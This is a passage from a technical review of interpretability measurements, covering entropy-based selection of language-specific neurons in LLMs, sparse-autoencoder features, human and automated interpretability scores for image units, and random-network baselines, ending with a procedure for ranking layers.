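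Tang and colleagues set the neurons selected for one language at a time to zero in LLaMA-2 70B and had the model answer general questions in six languages. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the rating of Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46. The table shows the points lost for every combination of removed neurons and answer language, where a negative number is a gain.

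| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Chinese | **1.84** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | **1.69** | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | **1.50** | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | **0.96** | 0.57 | 0.12 |
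| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | **1.32** | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | **1.02** |

Performance in each language fell most when that language's own neurons were turned off, and far more than when random neurons were. This is good evidence that the model uses the selected neurons, but weaker evidence that they are specific to one language. Turning off the Spanish neurons hurt French slightly more than Spanish, and turning off the Vietnamese neurons hurt French and Spanish as much as Vietnamese. This is partly because languages share neurons; about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons, for example, are the same. The damage looked more specific in LLaMA-2 7B when measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

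Adjusting these neurons can also change the language a model answers in. LLaMA-2 70B often answered in the wrong language, and replied in Indonesian to only 40% of Indonesian questions. Raising the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their usual level on Indonesian text increased that share to 99%.

Entropy computed from mean activations worked less well than entropy computed from frequencies: switching off the neurons it selected for Indonesian also damaged Spanish. Part of the reason may be that mean activations can be negative, which makes each language's share of the total meaningless. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen et al., 2025) reports that the average activation in Llama 3.1, a later model of the same type, is about −0.26 in English and similar in four other languages. Selecting neurons that are active on more than 95% of a language's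 tokens gave no clear pattern, probably because such neurons are active on nearly everything.

### Why so few English neurons?

LAPE assigned only 836 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B to English, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data. Their counts for BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mixture of languages, allow a rough check. The BLOOM totals below sum their counts across layers.

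| Language | Share of LLaMA-2's data | Neurons in LLaMA-2 70B | Share of BLOOM's data | Neurons in BLOOM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 836 | 33.68% | 445 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 5,153 | 18.13% | 653 |
| French | 0.16% | 6,082 | 14.46% | 680 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 6,154 | 12.16% | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 4,980 | 3.04% | 551 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6,106 | 1.39% | 2,823 |

The suggestion has some support in BLOOM, where languages with more data have fewer language-specific neurons, apart from Vietnamese. But the score itself could also produce a shortage of English neurons. A neuron that is silent on English and equally active on the other six languages identifies English perfectly, but its entropy is 2.58 bits out of a maximum of 2.81, so LAPE would never select it.

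*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many such neurons exist. Its method compares the distributions of a neuron's activation values across languages, rather than whether the neuron is on or off. For each pair of languages, it measures how much the two distributions overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). It then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least, and selects the neuron if no pair across the split overlaps by more than a threshold (0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B). It labels the neuron with the smaller group.

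This finds neurons that entropy misses, such as those like the steady unit C. Those neurons are active on every token, so their frequency entropy is at its maximum, even though their values can indicate the language.

In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE found 61 English neurons, while the new method found 188 that were specific to English alone. About 70% of the 188 had a negative average activation on English text. All 188 together averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages, whereas the French neurons averaged 1.13 on French and −0.03 elsewhere. The model therefore seems to represent English largely through low activation in certain neurons. When neurons shared with other languages are included, the new method assigned 264 to English, 347 to Vietnamese and 999 to Indonesian, compared with 61, 442 and 1,057 under LAPE. English still has the fewest, but much of the gap between it and the other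 languages under LAPE came from the way LAPE scores neurons.

### How much better is the newer method?

The paper tested the neurons by replacing each one's activation with its average over the other languages. Across seven languages, this raised the loss on the target language by an average of 1.20 nats per token for the new method's single-language neurons and 0.57 for LAPE's, even though LAPE had selected more neurons (4,587 versus 2,972). Moving random neurons in the same layers by an equivalent distance raised the loss by only 0.013, so the size of the change does not explain the result.

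Much of the advantage depends on this kind of replacement, however. Setting the neurons to zero instead raised the loss by an average of 0.37 nats for the new method and 0.41 for LAPE. The relative difference between the two interventions is greatest for English, where zeroing the 188 neurons raised the loss by 0.011 and replacing them with their averages raised it by 1.47. This makes sense if the neurons are nearly inactive on English. Zeroing them would then remove very little, but setting them to their averages on other languages would add a signal that the text is foreign, so they could just as well be called neurons for "not English".

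The paper's steering test supports this reading. The test involved changing the model's English neurons and activating those of another language to make the model switch to that language. The output was in the target language 1% of the time with LAPE's neurons, and 75% of the time with the English neurons that have negative averages.

The two methods also chose mostly different neurons. Only 989 of LAPE's 4,587 were among the new method's single-language neurons. Disrupting the other 3,598 harmed the target language about a third as much as disrupting the 1,983 that only the new method chose, and harmed other languages more. This counts against LAPE's score, which misses useful neurons and includes many with weak effects. The comparison is a little unfair to LAPE for Chinese, because the new method puts 93% of its Chinese neurons into groups shared with other languages, usually Japanese.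 Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons shared by just those two languages raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

LAPE is also weakened by its use of the gate, because later layers receive the gate multiplied by the second number. This product is positive about half the time in every language, so its sign barely distinguishes languages. In the paper, selecting neurons by the product instead of the gate reduced the ratio of damage on the target language to damage on other languages from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, and from 274 to 194 for the new method.

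### The layer profile

The language-specific neurons that LAPE identifies in LLaMA-2 70B are concentrated in the bottom and top layers. The second of the model's 80 layers has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and each of the last four has over 1,000. Tang and colleagues propose that the bottom layers convert each language into a shared representation, the middle layers work with it, and the top layers convert it back into words.

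A single activity threshold for all layers could exaggerate this pattern. Suppose one neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 3% of tokens in each of six other languages, while another has rates of 30% and 1.5%. Both have an entropy of 1.38 bits, but only the first passes an activity threshold of 51.5%. If all the neurons in a layer were active half as often, the layer could lose most of its selected neurons even though they preferred one language as strongly as before.

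*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that gates in Llama-3.1-8B were above zero 38% of the time in the first layer, about 16% in the middle layers and 48% in the last. A single threshold for all layers therefore removes relatively more neurons from the middle layers.

But the activity threshold can't fully explain how the neurons are distributed across layers. The first layer of that model is quite active and has only 43 of LAPE's 4,587 neurons, while the 29th of its 32 layers is active less often (31%) and has 691. The distribution-based method has no activity threshold, and it places 80% of its single-language neurons in the last eight layers, compared with LAPE's 67%. It applies the same overlap threshold to every layer, so it isn't a completely neutral check, but the concentration in the last layers is probably real.

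The concentration in the bottom layers is less general. In BLOOM, the first ten of 30 layers account for only ten of the 6,070 assignments of neurons to languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first four layers contain 3% of the neurons that LAPE selects. The peak in LLaMA-2's second layer may be specific to that family of models.

Some evidence for the division of labour does not depend on entropy. Tang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of the same text in different languages were most alike in the middle layers. To get a better layer profile from entropy, one could set a separate activity threshold for each layer and report the share of that layer's active neurons below a fixed entropy. Even then, a layer with more such neurons need not matter more, as the ablation experiments on image networks showed.

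### The choice of languages and texts

A neuron's score also depends on which languages are in the comparison. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Hindi tokens and 2% of tokens in English, French, Spanish and Chinese. Its entropy is 0.76 bits, and it looks like a Hindi neuron. If it is equally active on Marathi, which uses the same script, adding Marathi to the comparison raises its entropy to 1.40 bits. LAPE might then drop the neuron altogether, since it keeps only the lowest 1%. Nothing about the neuron has changed. (The number of languages has an effect too, as with image classes.)

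Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on which languages are included. Mondal and colleagues tried to avoid this by scoring each neuron in one language at a time, using the fraction of its activations above its own 90th percentile in that language. Taken literally, this fraction is 10% for every neuron, so the ranking presumably depends on how they averaged activations over sentences before finding the percentile. Without a comparison between languages, the score also gives no reason to call a neuron specific to one of them. The neurons it selected were largely different from those selected by LAPE.

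The neurons that the entropy score selects depend on the texts used as well as their language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the same score to cultures. They used Wikipedia to find neurons for six languages, including Danish, Persian and English, and a collection of proverbs, survey answers, literature and other material to find neurons for the six associated cultures. On average over four models, 56.7% of the neurons specific to a culture were not specific to its language.

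They interpret these as neurons for culture independent of language, which may be true of some. But the two sets of texts also differ in genre, and a neuron that responds to conversational Danish might be selected only with the second set. Repeating LAPE on Danish novels or news would show how many of the selected neurons change when the genre changes but the culture does not. Until then, the result is better evidence that the selection depends on the texts than that models store culture separately from language.

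### Language or script?

"Hindi" could also be the wrong label for what a neuron detects. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote sentences from Hindi, Russian, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters, without changing the words or their order. They ran LAPE again and compared the neurons it selected with those selected for the original text, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. If the neurons represented Hindi as a language, this overlap should be close to 1.

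In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the neurons for romanised text and those for the original script was usually below 0.3. The neurons for romanised text had almost no overlap with English neurons either, so the model was not simply treating the text as English. Shuffling the words within each sentence left an overlap often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results although they can translate romanised text fairly well, so failure to understand it does not explain the low overlap.

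These results are stronger evidence against the label than against the score. The neurons selected by entropy do respond to a narrow range of text, but that range is closer to "Hindi in Devanagari script" than to "Hindi". Consistent with this, when Tang and colleagues switched off LLaMA-2 70B's neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered partly in English and partly in Traditional Chinese characters, so it had not lost Chinese as a whole.

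Script probably isn't the full explanation, because French and Spanish share an alphabet and still have many separate neurons. Familiar tokens would explain more of the evidence, since romanising a text changes nearly all its tokens, shuffling it changes almost none, and French and Spanish have different common words. Verma and colleagues argue that tokenisation is not the whole cause, since the overlap stays low in the middle layers. However, neurons there may still depend on which tokens entered the model.

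They also appear to have romanised all the non-Latin languages together, which changed the comparison languages along with the one being tested. Although English needs no romanising, some neurons counted as English only when the other languages were in their native scripts. The most likely reason is that changing the comparison languages changed the entropies, which would be direct evidence that LAPE depends on the language set. Romanising one language at a time would separate this effect from the effect of script.

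Verma and colleagues also conclude that the neurons a model depends on most are those that stay the same when the surface of the text changes. Their word-order experiment supports this for Hindi. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the Hindi neurons that appeared with both normal and shuffled text multiplied perplexity by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons and 1.08 for neurons that appeared only with normal text. The romanisation experiment is evidence against it. Swapping activations between English and Hindi in the neurons common to both scripts changed perplexity by about 5%. Swapping them in the neurons found only with native scripts raised perplexity on English by 50% and made the model switch from Hindi to English.

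### Damage without improvement

If some neurons hold a model's ability in a language, strengthening them might improve its performance in that language. Mondal and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained each model on a task in English, then tested it in other languages with the target language's neurons set to fixed values. The tasks were XNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, which involves answering questions from a passage. The table shows the percentage correct for Llama 3.1 using the neurons LAPE identified.

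| Task and language | No change | Neurons at their mean for the language | Neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |

Setting the neurons to their usual activation level rarely helped, and it badly hurt Chinese question answering. Fine-tuning only the selected neurons did not help either, but that test was less informative because the training also adjusted the attention layers, and fine-tuning random neurons gave almost the same accuracy.

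Mondal and colleagues also say that zeroing the neurons does not greatly harm performance on the tasks, which is true for XNLI but not for XQuAD, where accuracy in Hindi fell from 38% to 23%. We would expect this difference if the neurons help the model produce text in a particular language, because XQuAD requires an answer in that language, whereas XNLI requires only a choice between three labels.

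These failures count against the broader interpretation that the selected neurons contain the model's competence in a language, but they don't show that LAPE chose the wrong neurons. A model can need certain neurons to write Hindi and still reason no better in Hindi when they are more active. Fixing a neuron at one value also erases any other information it carried about the sentence, which Mondal and colleagues consider the main reason for the harm.

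### Sparse-autoencoder features

One response is to replace neurons with sparse-autoencoder features, which are meant to represent one concept each. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapted LAPE to features of Llama 3.2 1B and two Gemma 2 models, using 15 languages. Most features are active on very few tokens, so the filters were changed to require that a feature be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. This excludes a feature for one common French word, which would have low entropy but be inactive on many French sentences.

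They assigned each feature to every language in which its activation frequency was at least half its maximum, and kept the features assigned to only one language. In Llama 3.2 1B, this left 540 of about two million features, mostly in the middle and late layers. Suppressing the features for one language raised perplexity mainly in that language. Counting which of the 540 features were active in a text also identified its language about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool.

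However, the selection as described has no upper limit on entropy. A feature that is active on 60% of tokens in one language and 29% in each of the other 14 would pass with a normalised entropy of 0.99. The rule compares the top language with the runner-up, so it is closer to purity than to entropy. Features don't solve the problem of script either. Verma and colleagues applied a version of this method to native and romanised text and found very little overlap between the two sets of features in any layer of Llama-3.2-1B.

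Andrylie and colleagues also tested whether the features are easy to describe. One language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activate it, and another used the description to predict whether new texts would activate it. Median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lower entropy correlated moderately with better scores. This is some of the more direct evidence that more specific features tend to be easier to describe, although the test covered only features that had already passed the language filters.

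The descriptions can still omit something as obvious as the language of the text. One English feature's description lists idioms, filler words and fragments of conversation, and another's lists the numbers, dates and punctuation of formal writing, but neither mentions English.

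## Tests against people and untrained networks, and what a ranking needs

Andrylie and colleagues tested their feature descriptions only on language models, so they did not measure whether people could understand them. For image networks, researchers have tested people's understanding directly by asking them to predict what a unit will do.

### Picking the image that activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues published the usual test in 2021. A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then is asked to pick which of two new images activates it more. A unit's human score is the fraction of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

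The test needs neither class labels nor verbal descriptions. A stripe detector should do well even though its class entropy is high, because a striped deckchair stands out beside a plain wall. A unit for one breed of dog should also do well, even if nobody can say which features of the breed activate it.

Its weakness is that it uses only extreme images. To make 20 questions about a unit, experimenters take the 200 photographs that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least from about 1.3 million in ImageNet. The 180 most extreme at each end serve as examples, and the other 20 as questions. The AlexNet unit for Monarch butterflies would probably get a nearly perfect score, because the test would leave out the tens of thousands of other pictures that activate it moderately.

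### The Machine Interpretability Score

Human answers are slow and expensive to collect. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) spent at least $12,000 on 767 units from nine image models, with about 30 participants per unit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program.

The program compares each question image q with the two sets of examples:

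d(q) = (average similarity to the strong examples) − (average similarity to the weak examples)

It then estimates the probability of a correct answer as

p = σ((d(strong question) − d(weak question)) / 0.16)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over the 20 questions. The similarities come from DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. The constant 0.16 is the only number fitted to the human scores, using 5% of the units. (The paper prints it as a multiplier, but then no unit could score above 0.65, and many score far higher.)

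Suppose the strong question image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.2 to the weak ones, while the weak question image has 0.25 and 0.3. Then d is 0.4 for the strong image and −0.05 for the weak one, and p is 0.94.

Across individual units, the automated score correlated with the human score at 0.80, close to the limit of roughly 0.82 set by the noise in 30 yes-or-no answers. When Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the scores of each model's units, the correlation rose to 0.98.

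The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, also reached at least 0.98 for model averages but only about 0.5 and 0.7 for single units. A score can therefore rank a handful of models almost perfectly and still be poor at identifying which of their units people can predict.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on units not yet tested on people. In each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest automated scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 participants. People did best on the highest-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the lowest-scoring ones. The correlation between the score and human performance was 0.85, though leaving out the middle of the range tends to raise a correlation.

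Zimmermann and colleagues had no participants to pay, so they could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ran from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Scores started high in the first layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers scored higher. The correlation with width was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but it was calculated from five averages, each over a large group of layers, so it is weak evidence about any two particular layers. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that width may correlate with other factors, such as depth.

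### Similarity among the strongest images

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a simpler automated score in an earlier paper, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They averaged the similarity between the five images that activate a unit most, and tried three kinds of similarity: average colour, LPIPS, and whether two images have the same label.

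The label version is closely related to purity. If each image is also paired with itself, the average is Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of the five images with label i. For three dogs and two cats, the average is 0.52 and purity is 0.6. One divided by this sum is the effective number of classes at q = 2, so the label version belongs to the same family as entropy and purity.

Klindt and colleagues had a program using LPIPS take the two-image test and checked whether it chose the same images as the participants in the 2023 study. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, the area under the ROC curve reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance). Agreement was worse in later layers, so they did most of their further analysis on an early layer. The comparison supports using LPIPS as a rough substitute for human judgment in those early layers. It doesn't directly test the five-image average, which they did not compare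 with people, or show how well any label-based score would do.

### The missing test of class entropy

None of these studies compared class entropy with people's ability to predict a unit's responses. If a unit's 200 strongest photographs all show the same class, people who can recognise that class should find the test easy. High entropy would be a less reliable sign of difficulty, since a stripe detector should also be easy to predict.

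Class selectivity and interpretability have similarly shaped training curves, which is weak evidence that they are connected. Ranadive and colleagues found that the class selectivity index of a ResNet-50 rose sharply in the first epoch. Zimmermann and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on the same thousand classes and found that its Machine Interpretability Score also jumped in the first epoch, to about 0.93, then declined for the rest of training. But they suspect that the early units detect colours and simple shapes, which people recognise easily and which need not be very class-specific.

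A direct test would take little work, since human scores for 767 units already exist. Someone could calculate class entropy for those units from the ImageNet labels, once over all images and once over the images that activate each unit most strongly, and correlate both with the human scores within each layer. The comparison should also include how often each unit is active. If rarely active units have low entropy and are also easy to predict, entropy might only be a proxy for sparsity.

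### Replacing labels with an image encoder

Some newer scores need no class labels. The MonoSemanticity score, from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measures whether the images that activate a unit resemble each other according to a separate image model, or encoder. It rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average over pairs of different images:

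score = Σ wₙ wₘ sₙₘ / Σ wₙ wₘ

Here wₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, and sₙₘ is the encoder's similarity for images n and m. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of by the total weight, but that would give rare features scores close to zero, and the paper reports some scores of 1.)

A feature for stripes can do well on this score without a label for stripes, provided the encoder represents striped things similarly. Pach and colleagues also compared the score with human judgments. They showed participants the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study used 1,000 such pairs and 71 participants, with three answers per pair. The majority agreed with the score for 79% of pairs overall, but for only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% when they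 differed most.

This is good evidence that large differences in the score match what people see in a unit's strongest images. The test differs from the two-image one because participants judged similarity and did not have to predict anything.

MonoSemanticity scores introduce a dependence on the encoder used to compare images. Pach and colleagues scored the same CLIP neurons with two encoders, and the average was 0.0135 with DINOv2 but 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP, which gives any two photographs a fairly high similarity score. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* reports an average similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3, and the MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order.

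The ordinary neurons in Pach and colleagues' comparison also have suspiciously uniform scores. With DINOv2, the average was 0.0135 in all five layers they tested, and the standard deviation was at most 0.0004. The rescaling probably causes this. After rescaling, an ordinary neuron has a middling activation on nearly every image, so nearly every pair counts, and the score is close to the average similarity of the whole dataset.

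This effect can be strong. In an invented example, a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on ten koala images and 0.5 on 990 other images. Each pair of koala images has a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair of images has a similarity of 0.0135. The neuron's score is 0.0138, although its ten strongest images are all koalas. If its activation on the other images were 0, the score would be 0.9. Class entropy is similarly sensitive to a constant background activation.

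This may help to explain why two studies disagree. Pach and colleagues found that autoencoder features scored far higher than the original neurons. In a smaller exploratory comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between a layer and two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on it. The score Zimmermann and colleagues used depends only on the images that activate a unit most and least, so a constant background would not affect it. The studies also used different image models, so the background is only one possible cause.

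Averages and maxima can also rank autoencoders in opposite orders. For one type of autoencoder on CLIP's last layer, widening it from 4 to 64 times the layer's width raised the best feature's score from 0.89 to 1.00 but lowered the average from 0.23 to 0.13. A very wide autoencoder has many chances to produce a feature that responds to only a few nearly identical pictures.

### Replacing the encoder with the autoencoder's own features

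Latent activation coherence, a score from July 2026, needs neither labels nor an outside encoder. It describes each image by the set of autoencoder features that are active on it, counting a feature as active if it exceeds its own average activation in training. For two images with active sets A and B, the similarity is

(number of features in both A and B) / (number of features in either)

A feature's score is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate it. If two bird pictures both activate features for wings, beaks and feathers, but one also activates a feature for sky and the other a feature for branches, their similarity is 3/5.

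The idea is that a feature for one concept will tend to appear in similar contexts. That is reasonable for wings but less so for a colour. A feature for red could respond to fire engines, strawberries and sunsets, which have little else in common, so it would score badly even though people could easily name it.

Duplicate features and sparsity in the autoencoder being evaluated can also inflate the score. If an autoencoder has ten copies of a feature that always activate together, images that share the feature share all ten, and the score rises. Sparsity matters because the feature being scored is always in both images' sets of active features. If each image has k active features and two images share only that one, their similarity is 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.053 for k = 10 but 0.008 for k = 64. A sparser autoencoder therefore starts with an advantage. This advantage is large enough to matter,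 since the paper reports an average of 0.084 for one autoencoder with k = 32. It could account for part of the higher scores that the paper found for one type of autoencoder at k = 10.

The evidence for the score comes from comparisons with other measures. The score's correlation with the MonoSemanticity score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders when the encoder was DINOv3. With CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

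The paper also reports that autoencoders with higher average scores lose more accuracy on a class when someone deletes the features most relevant to that class. With one feature deleted, the correlation between score and accuracy loss across 18 autoencoders trained on CLIP was 0.78 for the coherence score and 0.72 for MonoSemanticity. For DINOv3, the correlation was slightly higher for MonoSemanticity, at 0.88, than for the coherence score, at 0.84. But the autoencoders differed in how many features were active per image, and having fewer active features could both raise the score and concentrate a class in fewer features. None of the paper's five evaluations involved human judgements.

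### What untrained networks score

A score meant to reveal what a network has learned should be lower when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on several random versions. One random version used a model's weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these also replaced the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), while the other kept them.

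For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to distinguish passages with the right tokens highlighted from passages with the wrong tokens highlighted. In many settings, especially in the larger models, explanations of features from random networks did about as well as explanations of features from trained networks.

Scores fell almost to chance in one control, where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so that even a repeated word like "small" had a different vector each time. This suggests that the other random networks did well because they still produce similar activations each time a word appears, which lets an autoencoder find a feature for it. For example, one feature in a fully randomised model responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a company, Stark Raving Solutions.

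In one sense such a feature is perfectly interpretable, because a person can say exactly what activates it. But its score can't show that the feature reflects anything interesting learned in training. Heap and colleagues say that trained models do contain more complex features, but that the average score doesn't reveal them.

They also calculated a version of class entropy from the passages that activated each feature most strongly, treating each token as a class. This entropy tended to be lower in the random networks than in the trained ones. In the trained networks it rose with depth, as features came to respond to more than one word. If low entropy were a mark of quality, random networks would tend to rank above trained ones, and a trained network's early layers above its late ones.

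Heap and colleagues compared individual features in the largest model and found that, in the random networks, those with lower token entropy had better explanations. The relationship was weaker in the trained network because some features responded to many tokens and still had good explanations. Low entropy was therefore a less useful guide to how well a feature could be explained in the network people would want to study.

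The result may not carry over to object classes in image networks. A token's identity is already in the input, so a random network only has to preserve it, but working out whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog takes a lot of computation. Klindt and colleagues found that colour was a good predictor of which images activated the units of an untrained image network, and that labels became better predictors after training. Zimmermann and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its units depended heavily on colour. Low entropy over object labels might therefore be better evidence of training than low entropy over tokens. This still needs checking for each dataset, because colour alone can separate some classes, such as fish from tigers.

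Supervised tests check for particular concepts. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use sparse probing, which selects the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then tests whether a simple classifier can detect the concept in new texts from that feature alone. The 35 tasks include recognising professions, product reviews and programming languages. All the autoencoders scored higher than the language model's original channels, which scored 0.65 on the same test. Sparse probing is harder to pass than a test of whether a feature has any explanation, because the concept is fixed beforehand. But a few telltale words can identify a programming language or a profession, so a good result on these tasks also needs a comparison with a random network.

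### A procedure for ranking layers or models

Someone who wants to say that one layer or model is more interpretable than another could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the claim before calculating anything. Class entropy can support a claim that units are more class-specific, but any other claim about them needs a different measurement.

2. Use the same inputs, the same classes and the same way of reducing a feature map to one number. Treat thresholds, negative values and dead units alike too. With label-free scores, use the same encoder throughout.

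3. If the units are autoencoder features, compare autoencoders at several levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend this because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. Report how well each autoencoder reconstructs the activations as well. In one of Pach and colleagues' comparisons, allowing 1 active feature instead of 50 raised the average MonoSemanticity score from 0.07 to 0.37, but the share of the variation that the autoencoder reproduced fell from 75% to 31%. The features looked better partly because they left out more of the model.

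4. Calculate the score again with shuffled labels, and again on an untrained network with the same architecture. The untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the data. Heap and colleagues' results suggest trying more than one kind of random weights, since networks with weights on the same scale as the trained ones behaved more like the trained model than networks at their original starting point did.

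5. Compare equal numbers of units that are active equally often. If few units match, thin the data by keeping a random selection of the inputs that activate the busier units.

6. Draw new samples of inputs and of classes many times, and report how often the order of the layers or models changes. Resampling inputs alone isn't enough, because one layer might lead only on account of a hundred dog breeds. To compare training methods, train several networks with each method.

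7. Before comparing across layers, check whether the score predicts the thing claimed within each layer. Amjad and colleagues' ablations showed how a relationship can reverse when units from different layers go into one pool.

8. Test the claim on a sample of units with people, or with an automated test that has already agreed with people on similar units. The test should use new inputs and include moderate activations.

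The last step need not cover every unit. If people answer correctly three times out of four for a unit, 30 answers give that accuracy a standard error of about 0.08, which is too imprecise for ranking single units. The average over 100 units would be much more precise, so to compare two layers, it is better to test more units than to collect more answers about each one.

If several scores pass these checks, it is better to report them separately. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging their eight measures into one number because the weights would be arbitrary, and combining entropy, ablation and human scores would have the same problem.

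### An invented example

Consider two invented layers and a dataset of 1,000 classes with 50 images each, where each unit is either on or off. Each unit in layer 1 is on for 50 images picked at random from 200 classes. Each unit in layer 2 is on for 500 images picked at random from 100 classes. The layer 2 units are more class-specific, but random sampling would give them the higher average entropy, so someone who measured only entropy would conclude that layer 1 is more class-specific.

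| Invented data | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Looks more class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalised class entropy | 0.54 | 0.65 | Layer 1 |
| The same with shuffled labels | 0.56 | 0.85 | |
| Amount below the shuffled baseline | 0.02 | 0.20 | Layer 2 |
| Entropy with 50 activating images per unit | 0.54 | 0.52 | Layer 2 |

Layer 1 has the lower entropy only because its units are rarely active. Subtracting the baseline puts layer 2 ahead. Keeping a random 50 of the 500 images for each unit in layer 2 gives the same order.

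Subtracting a baseline can also rank layers incorrectly. Suppose the units in layer 1 responded to only 40 classes instead of 200, which would make layer 1 the more specific layer. Its average entropy would be 0.47, or 0.09 below its baseline. Layer 2 would still be 0.20 below its own baseline, so subtraction would wrongly rank layer 2 as more specific. Thinning would rank them correctly, with 0.47 for layer 1 and 0.52 for layer 2. Matching the layers' activity is therefore safer than subtracting a baseline when deciding which layer is more class-specific.
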